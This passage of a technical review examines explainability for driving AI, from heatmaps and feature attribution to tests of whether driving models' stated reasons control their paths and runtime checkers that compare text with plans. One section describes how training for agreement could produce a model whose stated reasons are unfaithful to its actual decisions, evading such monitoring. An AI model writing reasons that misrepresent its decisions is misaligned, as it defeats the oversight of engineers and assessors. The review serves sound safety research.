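Engineers can also change a feature directly. Suppose a feature that seems to represent strong light behind an object has a strength of 4 in the image of the woman. The engineers set it to zero and run the rest of the network, and the pedestrian score rises from 0.2 to 0.8. This is an intervention in Pearl's sense, made inside the network instead of on the road, and it is good evidence that the feature lowered the score. It is weaker evidence that the feature represents strong light behind an object, since the feature might also respond to headlights or white lorries. The edited activations may also be unlike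 any that a real image produces.

In 2025 Pach, Karthik and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to CLIP, a widely used image network. By changing individual features that the autoencoders found, they changed what a language model connected to CLIP wrote about a picture. The same year, however, Wu, Arora and colleagues compared methods on language models and found that sparse autoencoders were worse than simpler techniques at detecting concepts, and worse than plain written instructions at changing behaviour. Neither group tested whether engineers could use the features to diagnose a failure on the road.

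### From single errors to failure modes

An engineer with 5,000 misclassified images cannot study 5,000 heatmaps. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, describe HUDD, a tool that sorts such images into groups. They developed it with IEE, a Luxembourg supplier of sensors that monitor people inside cars. It works as follows:

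1. Use relevance propagation to make a heatmap of each misclassified image at every layer of the network.
2. Measure how different each pair of heatmaps is.
3. Group images with similar heatmaps, and keep the layer that gives the tightest groups.
4. Have engineers look at a few images from each group and work out what they have in common.

One of the networks classified a driver's gaze into eight directions and got 5,371 of 132,630 test images wrong. HUDD sorted the errors into 16 clusters, so an engineer who looked at five images from each would inspect 80 images, or 1.5% of the errors. The clusters revealed two problems that an engineer could not have identified from the network's 96% accuracy alone. In some clusters, the gaze was close to the boundary between two directions. In another, the eye was looking straight ahead, and the developers had provided no category for that direction.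 More training images could help with the boundary cases, but the missing category required a change to the network's outputs.

Fahmy and colleagues assessed the clusters using simulated faces, because a simulator records the exact angle of the head and eyes. They listed values likely to cause errors, such as a head turned completely to one side. They counted a cluster as having a plausible cause if its images were very similar in one of the listed properties and their average for that property was near a listed value. For gaze, drowsiness and head pose, 36 of 46 clusters met both conditions. Two of the others contained faces with visible white teeth, which had not appeared in the training images. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) gives an object in a child seat as another example of a cause.

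A property that the failures share is only a plausible cause, because something else they have in common may be responsible. If a network misses backlit pedestrians in winter, for example, the cause may be their dark coats. Fahmy and colleagues also retrained the networks with new images that resembled each cluster. The accuracy of the network that locates points on a face rose from 45% to 75%, but retraining without the clusters reached 74%, so the improvement does little to confirm the explanation. Across six networks, HUDD's advantage over the best alternative was between 0.3 and 2.1 percentage points. *HUDD* (2022), a later paper on the tool, suggests that this retraining lets engineers demonstrate that they took measures to improve safety. It does, but an assessor would also want to know how much those measures achieved.

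A second tool, SAFE, does not use heatmaps. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) describes how SAFE passes the misclassified images through a standard image network, separate from the one that failed, and groups those with similar features. By the same test as before, the median share of SAFE's clusters with a plausible cause was 86% for gaze, 100% for drowsiness and 90% for head pose, compared with 86%, 57% and 88% for HUDD. The large gain for drowsiness probably comes partly from dividing the errors into 26 groups instead of 14, since images in smaller groups tend to be more alike.

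SAFE never examines the network that failed, yet it did at least as well. This suggests such clusters mainly describe what the failing images look like, not how the network processed them. They are still useful for finding failure modes.

*Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) describes the third tool, SEDE, which turns each cluster of real photographs into a rule and tests it. SEDE searches a simulator for images that produce heatmaps similar to the cluster's, including some that the network gets wrong and similar ones that it gets right. A rule-learning program then looks for simulator settings that separate the wrong results from the right ones. For example, a rule might specify a head turned by more than 60 degrees and light at an angle above 45 degrees.

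Fahmy and colleagues obtained rules for 26 of 31 clusters. In one of the other five, the cause may have been jewellery, which the simulator could not draw. They generated 500 new images for each rule and compared the network's accuracy on them with its accuracy on random simulated images:

| Network | Random images | Images that fit a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Head pose, simpler simulator | 87.0% | 6.2% to 79.8% |
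| Head pose, more detailed simulator | 85.2% | 34.0% to 66.6% |
| Points on the face | 43.2% | 2.0% to 39.2% |

The difference was statistically significant for 25 of the 26 rules. This is considerably better evidence than a cluster, because the rule predicted failures in images that nobody had used to write it. Engineers can also use the rule to estimate how often the failure will occur, if they know how often drivers turn their heads that far in that light.

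A rule can still contain a condition that has no effect on the outcome. To check the example above, the engineers would have to move the light while keeping the head in place, then move the head while keeping the light in place.

Retraining with images that fit the rules raised accuracy on real photographs by 4.5 to 18.7 percentage points, and beat the best alternative by 6 to 10 points. For both head-pose networks, all the test photographs showed the same person, so the gains may be smaller for other faces. Most of the networks in these studies used AlexNet, a design from 2012, so the figures are a poor guide to how well the tools would work on a current driving model.

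### Do the heatmaps depend on the network?

Even a program that only traced outlines would produce a convincing heatmap that highlights the woman. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of heatmap methods. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, all at once or layer by layer, and made the heatmaps again. The random network has learned nothing, so a method that gives nearly the same map for it cannot be showing what the trained network learned. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

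Several popular methods did badly. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, though sharper than plain gradient maps, did not depend on the network's weights or training data. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed. For an image of a handwritten zero, most methods produced much the same map whether the network had been trained properly or on random labels.

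In 2020 Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found a similar weakness in several versions of relevance propagation, whose maps barely depended on the weights of the later layers. HUDD uses relevance propagation, so this may partly explain why SAFE could do without it.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the task. If a picture contains only a digit, a map can hardly highlight anything else, whatever the network's weights are. The paper therefore uses images that contain both a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object for each network, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. A method that fails the original test is therefore not necessarily useless, because its maps for a simple picture may just contain little information about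 the network.

Researchers still use the checks. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts them to networks that locate objects as well as naming them, such as pedestrian detectors. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the first check to a newer type of image network, designed to let people see how much each patch of an image matters. The network's heatmaps changed a great deal when its weights were random. A method should at least pass these checks, but its heatmaps may still be wrong, and for most networks nobody knows what the correct heatmap would be.

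### A positive score does not mean that more would help

Even if SHAP gives the contrast of the woman's coat a score of +0.3, more contrast might not raise the pedestrian score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a positive score doesn't guarantee this.

Suppose a network's only input feature is the image's contrast. Completeness forces the attribution for contrast to equal the network's score for a given image minus its average score. If these are 0.8 and 0.5, the attribution is 0.3. Two networks could share these values even if raising the contrast above its present value would increase one network's score and decrease the other's. An engineer who knows only the attribution therefore cannot tell whether more contrast would raise or lower the score from the network in the car.

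Their theorem covers any method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. (Linear here means that if the model simply adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends on its own effect alone.) Suppose an engineer uses the scores to decide whether the output depends on a feature near its present value. Let the sensitivity be the chance of correctly answering yes when it does, and the specificity the chance of correctly answering no when it doesn't. In the worst case over all the models that the network could represent,

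specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss also achieves this, with 0.5 for each. The theorem requires a class of models flexible enough to change their behavior outside the region of interest, and ordinary neural networks easily meet that condition.

Training might never produce a worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether attributions could predict which way a network's output would move when a feature changed, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, as did LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs near one input. On images, where the features were single pixels, no method did much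 better than chance. The experiments did not test larger regions, which might be easier.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring each feature separately can fail even for very simple functions, when a single group of features works together. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian only if it finds both a head and legs. The head and legs each get a Shapley value of 0.5, as they would in a detector that gave half a point for each. But hiding the legs reduces the score to zero in the first detector and to 0.5 in the second. This difference matters when a parked car hides somebody's legs. The paper shows that scoring groups of features can avoid this problem.

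Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing it directly, by changing the input many times and recording the output. They calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect a network's sensitivity to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This assumes a limit on how quickly the output can change. A computer can easily run a small network that often, but the number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The engineers with the backlit woman have an easier job if they already suspect the sun is the cause, since they need to vary only one thing.

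### Would people notice the problem?

A correct explanation doesn't help if the person reading it doesn't recognise the fault. In 2022 Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with planted shortcuts, such as a blurred background. They tested heatmaps, concept-based methods and methods that find the most influential training images. The methods were ineffective at exposing shortcuts the user did not already know about, especially ones that are hard to see, like the blur. Some heatmaps also suggested that a network relied on a shortcut when it did not.

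Glare is more like the blur than like the letters that revealed the Covid networks' flaw. A letter beside the body makes a bright spot on a heatmap, and a radiographer can see at once that it has nothing to do with disease. Low sun reduces contrast across much of the image, so the heatmap may not show a distinct spot.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect people from a bad model. The researchers asked 457 hospital clinicians in the United States to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician saw some cases without AI and others with a model's prediction, and the researchers randomized whether the predictions came with heatmaps. Half the predictions came from a reasonable model and half from a deliberately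 biased one, such as a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

Heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased models by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), leaving most of it in place. They may have had no effect, and even the top of that range would leave more than a third of the harm. The evidence of the bias was visible on the screen. According to Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps pointed to irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

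Explanations added little in a smaller study too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes how 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own and 87.7% with an AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap raised accuracy to 88.5%, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The review also describes how 118 people without medical expertise preferred counterfactual images to heatmaps and LIME, and rated them higher for understanding and trust. But trust is only desirable if the model is trustworthy, and people's opinions of an explanation may not reflect how it affects them. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not correlate with whether they followed the AI's suggestions.

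Engineers are better placed than these clinicians to check what an explanation suggests. A doctor has one patient and a few minutes, but an engineer who suspects that a network relies on bone density or bright sky can collect a thousand more images to test this. These results are therefore stronger evidence against a safety case that relies on a driver or remote worker to spot the AI's mistakes from an explanation than against using heatmaps to suggest experiments.

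### Should the network be readable from the start?

In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. She reasoned that an explanation produced afterwards has to be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model perfectly it could replace the model. She also rejected the common assumption that an interpretable model must be less accurate. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts have used to predict reoffending. Three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS did.

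This is convincing for criminal records, which have a few columns whose meanings are already clear. A camera image is millions of numbers, and nobody knows how to write three rules that find a pedestrian in them. Researchers have built image networks that are partly readable. The one in *Sum-of-Parts* adds up scores for groups of features, so the scores are part of the calculation instead of an estimate made afterwards. An engineer could see exactly how much the group containing the woman's legs contributed. But if it contributed very little, the engineer still wouldn't know why, because an ordinary network computed the score.

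Rudin's argument is stronger for the parts of a car that decide what to do with the detector's output. In the Tempe crash, investigators could trace the Uber software's failure to predict the woman's path to rules that people could state, but they had no such explanation for the changing classifications. Those rules were readable before the crash, though, and Uber had not corrected them, so a readable model makes a fault easier to find only if somebody looks for it.

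### What each family can establish about the missed pedestrian

For the backlit woman, the methods would give the engineers different kinds of evidence:

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients and Grad-CAM | Where the pedestrian score was sensitive to the image | What mattered there, and effects spread over the whole image |
| SHAP and Integrated Gradients | How the difference from a baseline divides among parts of the image | Whether changing a part would have led to a detection |
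| Counterfactual inputs | A similar image in which the network detects her | Which of several changes mattered, and whether a camera could record such an image |
| Concept-based methods | Whether "more backlit" lowers the score across many images | Causes that nobody named, or that usually occur together |
| Changing internal features | Whether a particular feature held the score down | Whether the feature means what its label suggests |
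| Clusters of errors | Which failures resemble each other | Whether the resemblance has anything to do with the cause |

None of these methods can show why the network came to work this way. McDermid and colleagues trace that to decisions people made during development, such as which images to collect. Engineers who blame a shortage of backlit pedestrians in the training data can test this by retraining two copies of the network, one with 5,000 more images of backlit pedestrians and the other with 5,000 more images of ordinary ones. They could then compare the two copies on images of backlit pedestrians that neither was trained on. Without the second copy, they could easily mistake the benefit of more data for proof that they had found the cause.

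## Do the reasons a driving model states explain what it does?

A pedestrian detector outputs boxes and scores, so engineers have to infer the reasons for its output. A driving vision-language-action model takes in camera images, writes text about the scene, called a reasoning trace, and plans a path. A trace might read "Slow down because a pedestrian is crossing ahead". If traces like this gave the real reasons for the car's actions, engineers could find the cause of many failures by reading a log.

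### From images to a sentence and a path

Much of the research uses NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, which anyone can download. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how they work:

1. An encoder converts images from several cameras, together with a record of the car's recent motion, into tokens, the units that a language model processes.
2. A vision-language model uses the tokens to write a reason, usually one sentence linking something in the scene to a driving decision.
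3. A second network, the path generator, starts from random numbers and adjusts them in small steps until they form a path. The path has 64 points, one for every tenth of a second.

If x stands for the images and past motion, c for the sentence and a for the path, the model draws

c ~ p(c | x), and then a ~ p(a | c, x)

The sentence may not explain the path, because the second expression also includes x. The path generator receives the images and past motion as well as the sentence, so it could plan a good path while ignoring the sentence.

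NVIDIA tries to train its driving model so that its actions match the reasons it states. The model first learns from recorded drives labelled with reasons. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for sound reasons and for paths that match them. NVIDIA reports that this second stage improved the match between reason and action by 37%.

*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 171 papers, warns that a system's text can look like reasoning even when a separate part of the system produced the action. This could make the text less useful as safety evidence than it looks. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) argues that engineers can question and audit a model that puts its reasoning into words, and that this matters to anyone certifying a car under ISO 21448. NVIDIA also hopes that the text will allow safety checks while the car is driving.

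A driving model's stated reason explains the car's behaviour only if it is true of the scene, the path carries out what it describes, and the path depends on it. A passenger's accurate commentary on the driver's actions would meet the first two conditions, even though it has no effect on the driving. Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the output, also requires the third. Researchers have to intervene to test whether the path depends on the stated reason.

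### Editing the reason

In October 2026 a group at KAIST, a South Korean university, published such a test of four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026). They let each model write its reason, edited the text, and had the model plan a path from the edited version with the images unchanged. One edit reversed the direction, so that "nudge left" because of a stopped truck became "nudge right". Others negated the decision, copied one from another scene, replaced the text with meaningless filler, or deleted it.

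Any change of wording might move the path a little, even if the meaning stays the same. They therefore also tried a paraphrase of each reason and subtracted its effect:

effect of an edit = shift caused by the edit − shift caused by the paraphrase

The shift is the average distance between corresponding points on the old and new paths. For comparison, they blanked the cameras, which shifted the paths by 2.4 to 3.3 metres. The table gives the shift from each edit as a percentage of the shift from blanking the cameras.

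| Model | Text deleted | Filler | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 17% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| ORION | 7% | 8% | −1% | 4% | 1% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 1% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 3% | 19% | 18% | 14% |

The presence of proper text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than its meaning did. Rewriting ORION's decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. AutoVLA was tested on the same recordings as the Alpamayo models, and it showed the same pattern on a second set. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded consistently to meaning. It had gone through reinforcement learning, whereas the version of Alpamayo-R1 that Manalu and colleagues tested had not, so that stage may have strengthened the link between the text and the driving.

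They conclude that the link is weak, since even the largest effect of a changed decision was about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. But that comparison is hard to interpret. For Alpamayo-1.5, a fifth means 0.64 metres on average and about two metres at the end of the path. If the edit changed a nudge to the left into a nudge to the right, this could be a large part of the movement needed to follow the new decision. If it told a car doing 30 mph to stop, following the decision fully would shorten the path by tens of metres, so 0.64 metres would be negligible.

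Manalu and colleagues also erased the object that a model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck, from the camera images, along with its shadow and reflections. They did this for 104 to 164 objects per model, for every model except ORION. The new text never referred to the erased object as if it were still there, which is good evidence that the text responds to the images. The paths did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right to nudging left, but its path stayed almost the same.

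Finally, they compared unedited text with unedited paths. When AutoVLA wrote that it would go left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 cases on one set of recordings and 66 of 74 on the other. The path matched the text in only 71 of 155 cases for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, no better than a coin toss. ORION made too few such statements to judge. The agreement between AutoVLA's text and path does not make the text faithful, because the editing test showed that the path hardly depended on the stated decision. Both may simply follow the driving instruction that AutoVLA receives as an input.

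The Alpamayo scores probably look worse than they should, because Manalu and colleagues judged direction from where the path ended, which can be misleading on a bend. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a case in which Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would nudge left around a rubbish bin. Its path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading because the road curved right. Relative to the centre of the lane, the car had moved about a metre and a half to the left, as stated.

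### The obstacle that the model detects and hits

A second study from October 2026, *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026), shows what can go wrong when information about a hazard has too little influence on the path. The researchers used the CARLA driving simulator to place a stationary obstacle in the lane 8 to 30 metres ahead of Alpamayo-1.5. They also made a copy of each scene without the obstacle. The model's planned paths ran into the obstacle in 58.1% of samples, and in 65.0% at sites with a different layout and appearance.

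On recorded drives from real roads, the figure was 2.5%, but this doesn't mean that the model is safe outside the simulator, because the objects in those recordings were mostly cars parked at the kerb and the driver had no need to brake. Recordings hardly ever contain the dangerous case, since human drivers rarely get close to a stationary object in their own lane while still moving at speed. A strict search of nuScenes, a widely used collection of recordings, found only a handful of such frames. A model with this fault could therefore do very well on recorded traffic, as the planner that could not see the road did.

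A planned path that hits an obstacle may not end in a collision, because the model replans many times a second and might correct itself. Cercola and colleagues checked this in a second simulator that reconstructs real drives. When they placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead, the rate of frontal collisions rose from about one in four runs to about four in five. At the relevant moments, stopping would have taken a deceleration of at most 1.4 m/s², a fifth of what Uber allowed its car in Tempe. In a stricter test, they added no vehicle and instead made the car in front stop somewhere it had actually been. In 24 of these scenes, the model had to brake to avoid the car. It slowed by about 2 m/s and still hit the car in 13 of them.

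Cercola and colleagues considered three possible causes. Each has its own test, and each would need a different repair.

| Possible cause | Test | Repair, if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The network does not represent the obstacle | Try to detect the obstacle from the network's internal numbers | Better cameras, or more training in recognising obstacles |
| The path generator cannot produce a safe stop | Give it the obstacle's exact position while it forms the path | Retrain or replace the path generator |
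| The network represents the obstacle, but this has too little influence on the path | Change one input at a time and see how far the path moves | Strengthen the connection between the two |

The first test used a simple classifier, trained to tell from the network's internal numbers whether an obstacle was present. It scored 0.998 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, yet in every scene with the obstacle 8 to 12 metres away, some planned paths ran into it. More training in recognising obstacles would therefore have been aimed at something that already worked. The classifier shows that the network contained the information, but not that the model used it.

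The second test makes use of the way the path generator works. It forms a path in steps, so the researchers could add a push at each one:

new path = old path + the generator's own step − η∇E

Here E is a penalty that grows as the path extends beyond a safe stopping point, ∇E is the direction in which E grows fastest, and η sets the strength of the push. The stopping point depends on the obstacle's distance and length, the length of the car's front end, and a margin. If the obstacle's centre is 20 metres away and the two lengths and the margin take up 8 metres, the path should end within 12 metres. The researchers did not change the network's weights.

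When the obstacle's exact position was supplied, contact fell from 58.1% to 14.5% at the original sites and from 65.0% to 6.0% at the new ones. All the remaining contacts at the original sites involved obstacles 8 metres away, where a car or lorry left no room to stop. In the 24 scenes in which the car ahead stopped, collisions fell from 13 to none. So the generator could produce a safe stop when made to.

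That leaves the third cause. The most striking evidence for it comes from a test in which researchers turned a stopped vehicle sideways, 8 metres ahead of the car. The share of reasoning traces in which the model wrote that it should stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned path changed by only 0.41 metres. In recorded traffic, removing the car's past motion from the input changed the planned distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Replacing the reasoning text with text from another scene had the smallest effect of all the changes they tried.

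Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. On the recorded drives, the length of the planned path was correlated with the car's past speed (0.645) but not with the distance to the stationary object (0.009). A careful human driver might show the same pattern, since nobody needs to brake for a car parked at the kerb. Any driver's path over the next six seconds also depends heavily on current speed, so removing past motion is bound to have a large effect. The twin scenes and the collisions are much stronger evidence for the diagnosis, because in those cases the model needed to respond.

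The 14.5% is also an experimental result that no car could rely on, because the researchers supplied a position that a real car would have to estimate. When they estimated the position from the model's own internal numbers, contact at the new sites fell from 65.0% to 11.7%, with no unnecessary slowing on empty roads. However, the estimator stopped working when they moved it to the other simulator. Retraining it there restored detection, but it still could not reliably tell a stopped car from one driving ahead, which is the distinction a braking system most needs.

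The failure may not be limited to Alpamayo. Senna, another driving model, often described a stopped vehicle in its text, but it chose to slow down or stop in 12% of cases whether or not the vehicle was in the way. All the hazards in the study were simulated, so nobody knows how often the failure would happen on real roads.

### Evidence that the text does steer the car

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Uber, appears to reach the opposite conclusion about the same model. The team replaced Alpamayo-1.5's text while the model drove along an empty road in CARLA. Text about a car that was not there shortened the planned path, and text about accelerating lengthened it. They call the text "strongly causal". As a control, they put the model's own text back in the same way, and the planned path did not change.

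Most of the disagreement comes from what each group changed and what it compared the result with.

| Study | Road | Change to the text | Effect on Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manalu and colleagues | Recorded traffic | Decision rewritten | Path moves 0.64 m on average, 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras |
| Cercola and colleagues | Recorded traffic | Text swapped between scenes | Smaller than the effect of changing any other input |
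| Nguyen and colleagues, single plan | Empty simulated road | Text about a car that is not there | 0.39 m less distance in two seconds |
| Nguyen and colleagues, repeated plans | Empty simulated road | The same text at every new plan | 20.1 m less distance after 5.9 seconds |

The effects on a single plan are small in every study, though Nguyen and colleagues found one that was consistent enough to be statistically very clear. It grew to 20 metres because they inserted the same text each time the model planned again. If plans follow past speed, as Cercola and colleagues found, each slightly slower plan would also make the next one slower. The empty road contributed too, since nothing in the images competed with the text. CARLA's images differ from the real ones Alpamayo learned from, which probably weakens the cameras' influence. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their effect sizes as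 upper limits.

They also put real obstacles on the simulated road and inserted text that falsely described the road as clear. With its own text, the model stopped every time. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. Four runs per condition is very few, but the results suggest that the text matters most when the visual evidence is weak, as it is for a woman with the sun behind her.

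If the text is faithful, meaning that it really controls the car, engineers can learn something from reading it, but a false sentence can also cause a crash. ORION's text was less faithful than Alpamayo's, even though it agreed with the car's actions more often. When Nguyen and colleagues took text that had made ORION brake and shuffled the words, the effect was practically the same. Repeating the single word "depicts" made it slow down about twice as much. An assessor who compared the two models only on how well their text matched their driving would have trusted the wrong one.

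Nguyen and colleagues report that Alpamayo-1.5 always stopped for a stationary car when it used its own text, but Cercola and colleagues saw it hit most of the stationary cars in their tests. In the Uber tests, the model's car approached from about 60 metres away at no more than 19 mph, which may have given it enough time to stop. Neither group tested that explanation.

### When fog changes the sentence

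If the text and path tend to go wrong together, the text could serve as a warning even if it doesn't influence the path. Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who work at NVIDIA, tested this with Alpamayo-R1. They added noise, fog, darkness or glare to the images from 1,996 recorded scenes and compared the results with those from the clean images. On average, the path moved by 4.1 metres when the text stayed the same and by 21.8 metres when the text changed.

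These distances combine the deviations at all 64 points of the path into one number. Dividing by eight, the square root of 64, gives a typical deviation per point of about 0.5 metres in the first case and 2.7 metres in the second. Likewise, the 5-metre limit above which a path counted as unsafe is only about 0.6 metres per point. A deviation of that size could be harmless on a wide road and might even be sensible caution in fog.

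When a changed sentence counted as an alarm, 83% of alarms were correct by this definition. The alarm caught 65% of the unsafe paths and went off for 10% of the others. It worked best under the mildest noise, where it caught 79% with 4% false alarms, and almost as well in light fog. Under the heaviest noise, it caught 63% with 27% false alarms. The model's text expressed no doubt, and stated just as firmly that the lane was clear when the images were badly degraded.

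Priyadershi and Frtunikj point out that a car in fog has no clean image to compare with, so the comparison cannot yet serve as an alarm. They suggest comparing each sentence with the one before it instead. They also acknowledge that they found only a correlation. Fog may disturb something that the text and the path both depend on, without either affecting the other.

They also stopped the model from writing at all, and its average error rose from 2.06 to 2.33 metres. The error may have risen because the model acts on the reasons it writes, or because it lost the computation it does while writing them. That computation could help even if the stated reason is not why the model chose the path.

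### Training a model to mean what it writes

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning functional if it improves the driving and faithful if it reflects how the model chose its action. They tried to train a model to reason faithfully. In order, the model describes the scene, justifies a move, names a manoeuvre and plans a path. A separate network checks whether each stage fits the one before, and whether the path fits the justification. Training rewards the driving model for passing these checks and for planning accurately.

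The model passed all the checks in 61.4% of about 20,000 scenes from Germany, where it had not trained. A version rewarded only for accurate paths passed in 43.4%, and one whose reasons had been graded by a general-purpose model passed in 57.5%. The model's paths were only about 4% less accurate than those of the version trained for accuracy alone. However, the gain over the graded version is modest, and the same company's model, Gemini, both labelled the examples used to train the checker and judged the final results.

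Foutter and colleagues also used image editing to add sudden hazards, such as a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. Their model responded properly in both its text and its path in only about five scenes (7.6%), and Alpamayo-1.5 did so in about three (4.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance, although they describe it as a 1.6-fold improvement.

Even with better training of this kind, agreement between a model's stated reasons and its path can't prove that the reasons produced the path. Foutter and colleagues show that a model whose path does come from its stated reasons must pass a perfect version of their checks. But a model could also pass by learning to write reasons that fit its paths perfectly while choosing the paths in some other way, and rewarding agreement might even teach it to do so. Only interventions such as those of Manalu, Nguyen and their colleagues can distinguish these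 two kinds of model.

### Checking the text against the path while driving

A car could still check the text against the planned path, even if no one knows whether the text is faithful. If the model writes that it will stop but plans to drive on, at least one of the two is wrong. Yu and colleagues at the University of Virginia examined 150 pairs of texts and paths from Alpamayo-1.5 to test how well this check would work.

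Their first finding was that 50 of the texts, a third of the total, were unreliable, which is a problem for any use of the text as evidence. Of those 50, 43 contained a claim that the images did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane. Texts about following another car or keeping to the lane were usually reliable, but only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes were.

The path did not match the text for 26 of the 100 reliable texts. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning, though most mismatches were harmless.

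Yu and colleagues then automated the check. One version was a simple program that compared key phrases with the path's speed and curvature. The others used an AI model to judge whether the text and path agreed. Giving the model the path's position relative to the lane, as well as its raw coordinates, helped every model they tried. With Claude Opus 5.5, false alarms fell from 15 to 4. In the table, all versions except the simple program used the lane information.

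| Checker | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Typical time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | Not measured |
| Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

The driving model makes a new plan every tenth of a second. Of the AI judges timed, only Jev could keep up, and it raised a false alarm for 30% of the matching pairs. Checking only some of the plans might be enough, since consecutive plans overlap. Waiting for two alarms in a row reduces false alarms, but it also catches fewer mismatches. With Qwen as the judge, the share of alarms that were correct rose from 58% to 88%, while the share of mismatches caught fell from 88% to 60%.

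When used as a safety alarm, the version with Claude flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths and 18 of the 91 safe ones. These figures cover only texts that people had already judged reliable, and a car on the road has nobody to make that judgment. The test left out eight of the 17 unsafe paths in the full set because their texts were unreliable. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so the rates would differ in ordinary traffic. They may also differ for Alpamayo 2 Super, which NVIDIA released in August 2026.

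Such a check would catch some cases of the obstacle failure. When the stopped vehicle stood sideways, Alpamayo-1.5 nearly always wrote that it should stop, so a path that continued would have clearly contradicted what it wrote. When the same vehicle faced along the lane, the model wrote this only about one time in ten. The rest of the time, the checker would have had no stated stop to compare with the path.

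## How does an explanation become part of a safety case?

Suppose engineers discover that low sun stops the detector from finding pedestrians. This discovery affects the safety case only when somebody connects it to a claim. An explanation can play at least five roles in a safety case, and earlier examples illustrate most of them.

| Role | Example of a finding | What changes in the safety case |
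|---|---|---|
| Supporting a claim that the model relies on relevant inputs | The pedestrian score falls when engineers hide the person, but not when they hide the sky | Engineers add evidence that the test results will hold on other streets |
| Revealing a missing requirement or a gap in the data | A gaze classifier fails on eyes looking straight ahead because it has no category for them | Engineers add a requirement, and a claim that the system meets it |
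| Justifying a fix | Retraining on backlit pedestrians ends the misses, but retraining on ordinary ones does not | Engineers add a claim that the fix dealt with the cause |
| Raising a defeater | An X-ray network relies on letters beside the patient's body | An assessor stops trusting a high test score |
| Setting a runtime limit | The detector is unreliable when the sun is low | Engineers narrow the operational design domain, and add a claim that the car stays within it |

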